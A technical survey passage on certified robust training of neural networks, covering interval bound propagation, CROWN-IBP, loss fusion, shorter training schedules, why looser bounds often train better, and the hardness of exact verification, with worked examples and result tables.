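Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit of a network a lower and an upper limit, and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. It takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. On most networks its limits are much wider than those of the linear relaxation, which is why Wong and Kolter dismissed it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can change the network until the intervals are nearly exact. They reached a proved error of 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3, compared with 43.10% for Wong and colleagues, and 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 78.22%. The linear relaxation stayed ahead only on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, with 46.11% against 49.98% for IBP.

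### The algorithm

Suppose that each input of a linear layer lies between known limits. Let μ be the vector of midpoints, or centres, of these intervals and r the vector of their half-widths, or radii. If the layer computes Wz + b, then

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each coordinate can move by its radius in either direction, so whatever the sign of a weight, one of the two directions raises the output and the other lowers it. In the first layer, where every radius is ε, this is the exact formula for linear classifiers again. Working with centres and radii takes two matrix multiplications per layer, whereas computing the lower and upper limits separately would take four.

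A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it maps the interval from l to u to the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Applying the activation to both endpoints also works for any other activation that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

At the last layer, Gowal and colleagues bound the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's. They merge this subtraction into the layer's weights and propagate the intervals directly to the margins. Computing a separate interval for each score and then subtracting the rival's upper limit from the correct class's lower limit loses precision if both scores depend on the same units. For example, suppose a single hidden unit z lies between 0 and 3, the correct score is 2z + 1, and the rival's is z. The separate intervals run from 1 to 7 and from 0 to 3, so they only prove that the margin is at least −2. Subtracting first gives a margin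 of z + 1, which is at least 1. The resulting bounds go into the loss in the same way as Wong and Kolter's.

On one graphics processor, a pass through the MNIST training set with a small network took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with interval training. Adversarial training with seven attack steps took 8.5 seconds, and Wong and colleagues' method with 50 random projections took two minutes.

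### Where the precision goes

In the small network with two ReLUs, the data point (1, 0) and radius 1 give input intervals with centres 1 and 0, both with radius 1. The inputs to both hidden units then have centre 1 and radius 2, because the radius is computed with |W|, which drops the minus sign in a₂ = x₁ − x₂. These inputs lie in [−1, 3], so the units' outputs lie in [0, 3]. The margin z₁ − z₂ + 2.5 has centre 2.5 and radius 3, so its lower bound is −0.5. The corresponding upper bound on the loss is log(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.974, about twice the true worst case of 0.474. Because the lower bound on the margin is negative, the intervals can't certify the point, although the network is robust there.

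Each hidden unit's interval is exact for that unit alone. The error arises when the last step treats the two units as independent. A margin of −0.5 requires z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3 at the same input, but z₂ reaches 3 only at (2, −1), where z₁ is 1. The pairs (a₁, a₂) that the ball can produce form a tilted square, which fills only half of the box given by the two intervals. The linear program reaches 0.25 because it ties both units to the same x₁ and x₂.

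Intervals sometimes give a tighter bound than Wong and Kolter's fixed slope. At (−1, 0), both ReLU inputs lie in [−3, 1] and both outputs in [0, 1], so the interval bound is 0 − 1 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is the true minimum. The fixed slope gives 1.25 because its lower line for the first unit drops to −0.75 at the left end of the input range, whereas the interval stays at zero or above, as the ReLU's output does.

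### The same idea from program analysis

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) trained networks with intervals before Gowal and colleagues did. It started instead from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs without running them on every possible input. The technique replaces single values with descriptions of sets, and each operation with a rule that turns one description into another that contains every possible result. The paper's system, DiffAI, applies this to networks and makes the computation differentiable, so that training can minimise a loss on the resulting sets.

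The choice of description determines the balance between speed and precision. Using boxes gives interval bound propagation. Zonotopes, which represent each unit as a linear function of shared error variables, retain some of the relations between units but take more computation.

DiffAI aimed to scale provably robust training to larger networks. According to *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), the first attempts at such training handled at most two convolutional layers. That paper extended DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which are much deeper. It added layers that adjust the precision of the abstraction inside the network, and a small language for writing objectives that combine ordinary losses with losses on sets.

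Gowal and colleagues kept the boxes but changed the training. They replaced Mirman and colleagues' softplus loss on each margin with cross-entropy, merged the last layer with the margins, and introduced the bounds gradually. They concluded that reaching tight proved errors did not require tighter descriptions such as zonotopes.

### Introducing the bounds gradually

Early in training, the intervals are so wide that the bound on the loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore train on a mixture:

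κ × (loss on the unchanged image) + (1 − κ) × (bound on the worst-case loss)

Training starts with a warm-up on the ordinary loss alone, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. During the ramp-up, ε then rises evenly to its target while κ falls to 0.5 or 0. On CIFAR-10, training took 100,000 steps, or 3,200 passes through the data (epochs), with 5,000 steps for the warm-up and 50,000 for the ramp-up. The target radius was often larger than the one used in testing, because this gave better guarantees on new images. On MNIST, for example, the network with the best results at radius 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

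In the small network, training can tighten the bound. The interval bound on the margin is 2.5 minus the upper limit of the second unit, so gradient descent lowers that unit's bias. Once the bias has fallen by 3, the second unit outputs zero throughout the ball. The interval bound then equals the true minimum of 2.5, but the second unit no longer contributes anything near this data point.

Gowal and colleagues tested their changes separately on MNIST at radius 0.4. The table gives the median error proved with intervals over ten runs. Every run used the gradual rise in ε.

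| Network | Softplus loss | Softplus, merged last layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

The ramp-up mattered most, because without it none of the networks trained. The best accuracy was then 11.35%, which a network gets by labelling every test digit a 1. Merging the last layer helped the small network by almost four percentage points under the softplus loss but made little difference to the large one, which had more capacity to adapt to the looser bound.

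The weight κ mainly trades error on unchanged images against proved error. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different final values of κ. When κ fell from 1 to 0.5, the network mislabelled 49.01% of unchanged images and had a proved error of 72.68%. When κ fell to 0, the figures were 58.43% and 70.81%. Keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss thus lowered the error on unchanged images by more than nine points and raised the proved error by less than two.

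Gowal and colleagues checked how tight the intervals had become by comparing them with an exact solver on their best networks. They gave the solver ten minutes per image and then tried a linear program. They counted any image that remained undecided as an error, so the right-hand column may slightly overstate the true robust error.

| Data set and radius | Proved error, intervals | Proved error, solver |
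|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

Except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, intervals alone prove nearly everything that the solver can. The figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from a network that was also trained on an adversarial loss, as Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues. Without that loss, the proved error was 73.52% with intervals and 72.91% with the solver, so intervals account for only part of the improvement over Wong and colleagues' 78.22%.

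As with the linear and semidefinite bounds, a network trained with intervals may not suit other bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with intervals on MNIST at radius 0.3. The proven upper limit on its robust error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN's linear bounds and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bounds. All three limits are valid, so the true robust error is at most 10.68%, but on an ordinary network the order would be reversed. At radius 0.1 the limits were much closer, at 5.83%, 7.05% and 8.90%.

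### A linear bound for the last step

Gowal and colleagues observed that interval training leaves much of a network's capacity unused, which favours larger networks. They also observed that the intervals are more likely to explode early in training in larger networks, and suggested using a tighter relaxation in the first stages. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea into CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with CROWN's linear bounds.

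Linear bounds are slow mainly because they run the backward pass for every hidden unit as well as for the margins. CROWN-IBP instead gets the hidden units' limits l and u from a single forward pass with intervals, then runs the linear backward pass only for the margins. With ten classes, it therefore carries at most ten sets of coefficients back to the input. On a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' method with 50 random projections took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory.

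In the small network, the forward pass bounds both ReLU inputs between −1 and 3. CROWN sets the slope of an unstable unit's lower line to 1 if u is larger than |l|, and to 0 otherwise, so the first unit gets slope 1. The second unit gets the chord, as before. From the backward pass, the margin is at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.75, whose minimum in the ball is 0. This minimum is just too low for a certificate, but the bound on the loss falls from 0.974 to 0.693.

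During training, Zhang and colleagues average the two margin bounds:

(1 − β) × (interval bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. The weight on the linear bound, β, normally starts at 1 and falls to 0 during the ramp-up, so the last part of training uses intervals alone. Zhang and colleagues lower β because they found that training with linear bounds alone restricts the network's weights too much at large radii. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where linear bounds had done well, they kept β at 1 throughout.

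Keeping β at 0 from the start gives plain interval training, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of the linear bound. With the same large network, the best proved error fell from 8.47% to 7.02% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 70.81% to 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In both cases, the two methods had the same objective at the end of training, so the gain came from the better start. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the error fell from 55.19% to 46.03%, but the linear bound was also used in the final proof.

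Zhang and colleagues also tested whether CROWN-IBP was less sensitive to its settings. They trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10 with ramp-ups of different lengths, and compared the best, median and worst results. CROWN-IBP did better throughout. With a short ramp-up and no ordinary loss in the mixture, plain interval training failed to converge reliably on all the architectures.

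### One bound for the whole loss

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP still takes longer as the number of classes grows, because each rival needs its own margin bound. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) removes this cost with a technique called loss fusion. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of

S = 1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin over rival i. Instead of inserting a separate bound for each margin into this formula, as Wong and Kolter do, loss fusion treats S as the output of the network and computes a linear upper bound on it directly. Since S is a single number, one backward pass is enough, however many classes there are.

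The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two rivals have margins 1 + t and 1 − t, where t depends on the image and ranges from −1 to 1. Both margins have a minimum of 0, so the separate bounds give S ≤ 3 and a loss of at most 1.099. But the two minima occur at opposite ends of the range. Bounding each exponential from above by its chord makes the terms in t cancel, so S is at most 2 + exp(−2) and the loss is at most 0.759, which is its true maximum.

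Training was still long despite the saving per step. The published CIFAR-10 run with loss fusion lasted 2,000 epochs, including 900 for the warm-up and ramp-up, and reached a proved error of 66.62% at 8/255.

### Shorter schedules

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found two reasons why interval training needed such long schedules: the starting weights and the intervals' tendency to switch units off.

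Standard methods choose the starting weights so that ordinary signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. In an ordinary sum of n inputs, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In |W| r nothing cancels, so the same weights that keep the signal stable make the intervals wider. Shi and colleagues calculate that the average width grows at each layer by a factor of

(n/2) × (average absolute weight)

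The factor ½ accounts for the ReLU, which removes half of the width on average at the start of training. With the common Xavier initialisation, the growth factor is √n/4, which is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per unit and about 45 for one with 32,768. The factors of successive layers multiply. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

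The other cause develops during training. A unit that is off throughout the ball has an output interval of width zero, while a unit that is always on passes the full width of its input interval to the next layer. Minimising the bound therefore pushes units towards being off, as in the small network above. If too many units are off, the network loses capacity, and no gradient flows through them to turn them on again.

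Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation after every layer. It shifts the units' inputs towards zero, which loosened Wong and colleagues' linear bounds but helps interval training because fewer units stay off. Earlier interval methods used batch normalisation in only some layers or not at all.

They also add two penalties while ε is rising. The first applies when a layer's average interval width exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. The second applies when either the always-on units or the always-off units contribute much more than the other group to the layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final stage is ordinary interval training.

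The ablation used a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five runs of each version. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

| Version | Proved error, 70 epochs | Proved error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| no batch normalisation | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| normalisation after every layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
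| the same, with new starting weights | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| new weights and width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| new weights and balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| both penalties, old weights | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| both penalties and new weights | 68.81% | 65.58% |

In the longer runs, full batch normalisation gave the largest improvement, about 2.4 percentage points. The new starting weights followed most directly from the analysis, but they helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the new weights reduce the variance of the network's outputs, which may harm training while ε is still small, and report that they matter more in deeper networks. The weights' effect on the widths also faded quickly. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio between the last layer's width and the input's was 16.29 with the old weights and 11.56 with the new ones, but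 by the fourth epoch it was 11.90 and 11.24.

The best run reached 65.03% after 160 epochs, compared with 66.62% for the older 2,000-epoch run with loss fusion. The new run took about 9,500 seconds on one GPU, while the older one took about 52,000 seconds on four. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 80 epochs gave a proved error of 82.36% at radius 1/255, compared with 84.14% after 800 epochs in the earlier work.

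Much of the saving came without the new weights or the penalties. Plain interval training with full batch normalisation averaged 67.01% after 160 epochs, close to the 66.94% that CROWN-IBP reached after 3,200. With the same normalised network and the short schedule, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse, averaging 69.67%. So CROWN-IBP's advantage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments does not hold for every architecture and schedule, though Shi and colleagues tested only the fused version because the original was too slow.

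## Why looser bounds often train better

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet networks trained with them often reach higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five bounds under equal conditions. They trained each small network with one bound and certified it with the same bound. They measured each bound's tightness on an MNIST network with ordinary training, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy at 100 radii. The table gives certified accuracy for their convolutional networks.

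| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hybrid boxes | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

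Hybrid boxes keep the exact linear relations between units and use intervals only at unstable ReLUs. Here, CROWN-IBP uses its linear bound until the end of training instead of switching to intervals as it normally does.

Looser bounds do not always train better. *CTBENCH*, which tuned every method with the same care, compared interval bounds with the loss-fusion version of CROWN-IBP on a larger network. CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 (22.14% against 19.82%), but lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

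The result for hybrid boxes is the most puzzling. They are provably tighter than intervals, so with any given weights they certify every image that intervals certify. The best certified accuracy that any weights can reach on a given set of images is therefore at least as high with hybrid boxes. Training with them still produced worse networks, so Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds worse weights when the bound is tighter.

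### Jumps and curvature in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues explain this with two properties of a bound as a function of the network's weights, which they call continuity and sensitivity. Both show up in a network with a single weight w:

output = max(0, x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the input of the ReLU ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, and the lowest output is exactly 1. Suppose that training tries to raise a computed lower bound on this output. Three of the methods give:

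- Intervals: 1, which is exact.
- CROWN: 1 if w is at most 0, but w if w is positive, because the slope of the lower line switches from 0 to 1.
- Wong and Kolter's fixed slope: (1 + w²)/2.

The CROWN bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, although the true minimum does not change. At w = 0.1, following the gradient increases w, and the gradient does not reflect the bound of 1 at w = 0. A bound is continuous if it has no such jumps. Jovanović and colleagues prove that intervals and Wong and Kolter's bound are always continuous, while the other three bounds are not. The hybrid box bound jumps when a unit becomes stable, because it then replaces an interval with an exact relation.

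Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous here but curves into a valley at w = 0 that the true minimum lacks. It curves because the chord's slope, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two functions of the weights. To measure the effect, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. They define the sensitivity as the highest degree that can occur. It is 1 for intervals and hybrid boxes, whose bounds are piecewise linear in δ. For CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound, it can reach 6M² in a network with two hidden layers of M units, or 60,000 when M is 100. These large values are upper limits, so an actual network may behave much better. But high-degree functions can have many local optima, and Jovanović and colleagues show a case in which gradient ascent on Wong and Kolter's bound gets stuck at one, while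 ascent on the looser interval bound reaches a higher value.

The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the jumps. Another experiment comes closer by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which gives a looser bound that is still continuous. Letting the widening vary up to the same maximum gives a slightly tighter bound with jumps, and a parameter controls how many. On MNIST, with a maximum widening of 2, the continuous version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on average over four runs. The version with the fewest jumps reached 78.3%, but one with many more reached only 24.9%. With a maximum of 0.01, all versions were between 85.4% and 86.2%. A tighter bound can therefore be worth a few jumps, but many jumps can ruin training.

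But continuity and sensitivity do not predict how the bounds rank. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet it beat Wong and Kolter's continuous bound in every test. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that how much each property matters depends on the setting. They also tried to fix the bounds, but a change that improved one property often harmed another. For example, giving CROWN a lower line that never switches made it looser and created jumps elsewhere. None of the modified bounds outperformed intervals.

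In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) offer a related explanation, that the smoothness of the loss matters as well as the tightness of the bounds. They look at how much the loss varies along the path that training takes. Interval training starts with a higher loss than training on tighter bounds, but its loss varies less and ends up lower. The researchers built a method with bounds about as tight as CROWN-IBP's and a loss about as smooth as interval training's, and it did best of the four methods they compared. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind this explanation assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, meaning one whose rate of change is limited. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hybrid boxes violate this assumption because they are discontinuous.

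### How training makes intervals tight

Difficult optimisation explains why tight bounds do badly, but not why such a loose bound does well. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies how interval training changes the network. It defines propagation tightness, τ, as the width of the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce, divided by the width of the computed output intervals. τ is 1 when the intervals are exact and close to 0 when they are far too wide.

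For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the radii of the boxes are

smallest box: |W₂W₁| ε

intervals: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. The only difference is whether one takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices or before. The small network with two ReLUs behaves like this around (1, 0) if the radius is small enough to keep both units on. Its margin is then 2x₂ + 2.5, which can move by 2ε. The input x₁ affects the margin through both units, with weights 1 and −1, and the two effects cancel. Intervals add them instead and give a radius of 4ε, so τ is 0.5.

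Intervals are exact for two linear layers if and only if such cancellation never happens. For every input and output, the nonzero products of the weights along the paths between them must all have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. If no weight is zero and W₂W₁ is a 10 × 10 matrix, one can freely choose only 19 of its 100 signs, and these determine the rest.

Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues calculate that τ is about √(π/(2n)), where n is the number of hidden units, or 0.056 with 500 units. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't help, because it changes the widths of the computed intervals and the smallest box by the same factor. The starting weights of Shi and colleagues therefore keep the intervals from growing but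 don't make them tighter relative to the smallest box.

Interval training raises τ. Mao and colleagues prove this for linear networks under further conditions on the gradients, and measure it on ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, they approximate τ by computing it in the limit of a very small ball, where no unit is unstable. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. The following measurements come from a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R and SABR both combine attacks with intervals. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.

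| Training | Radius | Tightness τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
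| intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, which supports the view that tight intervals act as a strong regulariser, limiting what the network can fit. At 2/255 this constraint is stronger than necessary. IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy there with a tightness of only 0.033, because a stronger verifier can certify the network without tight intervals. At 8/255 the two networks with tightness above 0.9 have the highest certified accuracy, so the gain in certified accuracy seems to justify the loss in standard accuracy at large radii.

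The theory also favours wide networks over deep ones. Suppose that a linear layer compresses an image with many pixels to k numbers and a second layer reconstructs it. If the images vary in only k directions, the two layers can reconstruct every image exactly, but they enlarge a box around it. For random directions and k = 100, the smallest box that contains the outputs is about 8 times as wide as the original, and the box that interval arithmetic computes is about 64 times as wide. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the accuracy that intervals could certify on the training images peaked at seven layers and fell with more. Widening the layers kept raising it, but by less each time. On test images, doubling the width raised the certified accuracy of interval training only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

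### Making tight bounds trainable

If jumps and poor local minima are what hold tight bounds back, removing them should restore the advantage of tightness. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, test this by replacing the loss L at the weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + e), where e is normal noise with standard deviation σ

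Smoothing provably makes the loss continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that L does not grow too fast, and makes local minima less sharp. In the network with a single weight, it turns CROWN's sudden drop at w = 0 into a slope that gradient descent can follow. On a small convolutional network, noise with σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

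The average has no usable formula, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. The first, called PGPE, draws random changes e and computes the loss at θ + e and θ − e. It then adds up the changes, each weighted by the difference between its two losses. This doesn't require the gradient of the bound. In the following table, "smoothed" refers to this method. One exact verifier checked all the networks. The paper's DeepPoly bound is mathematically identical to CROWN.

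| Bound used in training | MNIST, 0.1: ordinary | MNIST, 0.1: smoothed | CIFAR-10, 2/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 2/255: smoothed | CIFAR-10, 8/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 8/255: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 37.69% | 34.09% | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 35.75% | 37.51% | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

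Intervals give the highest certified accuracy in all three settings with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does with smoothing. This reversal is good evidence that optimisation caused CROWN's weaker results under ordinary gradients, because the smoothed runs differ from each other only in their bounds. Comparing smoothed with ordinary training is less reliable, since the smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network. In a separate MNIST test, that starting network already had 94.02% certified accuracy, and smoothed training with 256 samples per step raised it only to 94.19%. This took 304 GPU hours for a network with about 5,000 parameters. With 1,024 samples per step, accuracy reached 94.50% after 1,192 GPU hours.

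The second method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and takes only twice the computation of ordinary training. However, it does not always follow the smoothed loss, so the theorem does not fully cover it, even though it is the method that scales. In the single-weight network, CROWN's gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, and averaging these gradients cannot capture the drop at the jump.

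On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 parameters reached 45.36% certified accuracy with intervals, 53.16% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS. CROWN beat intervals by almost eight percentage points without smoothing, and smoothing added less than two more. The paradox is evidently weaker at small radii than the first experiments suggested. CROWN requires too much computation for the seven-layer network with 17 million parameters that most recent work uses. The best result for CROWN with RGS was 59.34%, on a network with 1.25 million parameters, while *CTBENCH* reports 64.41% for the larger network with a loss that mixes attacks and intervals.

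At 8/255, CROWN did worse than intervals even with smoothing. The same five-layer architecture reached 25.25% with CROWN and RGS, compared with 29.12% with intervals. Starting CROWN from the interval-trained weights gave 29.25%, 0.13 points more than intervals alone. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need stronger regularisation at large radii than CROWN provides, which agrees with the tightness measurements of Mao and colleagues. Current work still relies on intervals. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both build on losses that combine intervals with attacks to recover some of the lost standard accuracy.

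### What intervals can and cannot express

Networks with tight interval bounds can still represent a wide range of functions. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function f on a bounded region and any tolerance above zero, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within that tolerance of the true minimum and maximum of f on the box.

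The proof cuts the range of f into thin slices. For each slice, it builds a subnetwork that outputs 0 where f is clearly below the slice and 1 where f is clearly above it, then adds the outputs. The outputs are all lowest where f is lowest and highest where f is highest, so adding their intervals loses almost no precision. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that it is small or that gradient descent would find it. According to Mao and colleagues, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to more activation functions and characterises how hard the construction is.

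A later theorem seems to suggest the opposite. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that if a ReLU network has the same output at several inputs, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval bounds that include this output, even if the network never produces it there. For example, the absolute value, written as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), equals 1 at −1 and at 1. Between −0.5 and 0.5 it is at most 0.5, but each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the interval upper bound on their sum is 1.

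This matters for classification because a margin is zero wherever the label changes. Suppose a network with one input has a margin of zero at two points and a positive margin everywhere between them. By the theorem, some interval strictly between these points has an interval bound that includes zero. The label is constant on that interval, but interval bounds cannot certify this for any choice of weights.

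The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a small error and a different network for each tolerance, while the second rules out a single network that is exact on every box. For the absolute value, a network with a tolerance of 0.01 can wrongly include the value 1 only on boxes that reach as far as −0.99 or 0.99. With a smaller tolerance, the boxes where this can happen must reach closer to −1 or 1, but some always remain. Data points well away from a change of label can therefore have interval certificates in principle, so the second theorem alone cannot explain the low accuracy of interval-trained networks.

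Even a tight relaxation can be inexact if it relaxes each ReLU separately. On the small network, the linear program gave a bound of 0.25 instead of the exact 0.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which take the smallest convex set around the joint inputs and outputs of several units in a layer. Applying this to both units of the small network, using only the values that the ball can produce, gives exactly 0.5, because the margin is linear in the units' outputs and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set around it.

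However, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations are also inexact for general ReLU networks. They can be made exact by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, or by dividing the input region into convex parts and bounding each part separately. Adding ReLUs does not make single-neuron relaxations exact, and dividing the region is less efficient for them. The paper proposes designing training methods for multi-neuron relaxations as a next step. PGPE could already train on these bounds because it needs no gradients, but Balauca and colleagues expect the computation to limit this to small networks, such as those in aircraft control or embedded medical devices.

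## Checking the trained network

A network can be trained with one bound and certified with another. Once the weights are fixed, a verifier can take minutes on a single image, so it can use methods that are too slow for training. The certificate depends only on the finished network and the soundness of the verifier, so the training loss need not be a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues point out that the best recent methods train on unsound approximations of that loss, which combine adversarial attacks with interval bounds. They certify their own networks after training with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

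Researchers usually try the fastest method first. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) applies intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to each image in that order, moving to a slower bound only if the faster ones fail. All three are incomplete verifiers, which are sound but may return "unknown". The paper uses these bounds to choose the training settings, then checks the most promising networks with a complete verifier, which is also sound and settles every case if it has enough time.

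### Why exact verification is hard

Kaulen and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known algorithm finds a counterexample quickly in every case. The running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially with network size.

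The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, each clause lists three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. To turn this into a robustness question, let each input xᵢ range from 0 to 1, which is an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the midpoint. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes the unit

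max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

With inputs of 0 and 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To penalise values between 0 and 1, add for each variable the term

max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1)

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an assignment that makes every clause true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the margin stays positive could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

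*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes 100 test networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each. Only half of the formulas have a solution. Because the right answers are known in advance, the networks can expose bugs in verifiers.

### Switches, and the limit of separate relaxations

The verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake gives each unstable ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input a between l and u and output z, the conditions are

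z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ u s

z ≤ a − l(1 − s)

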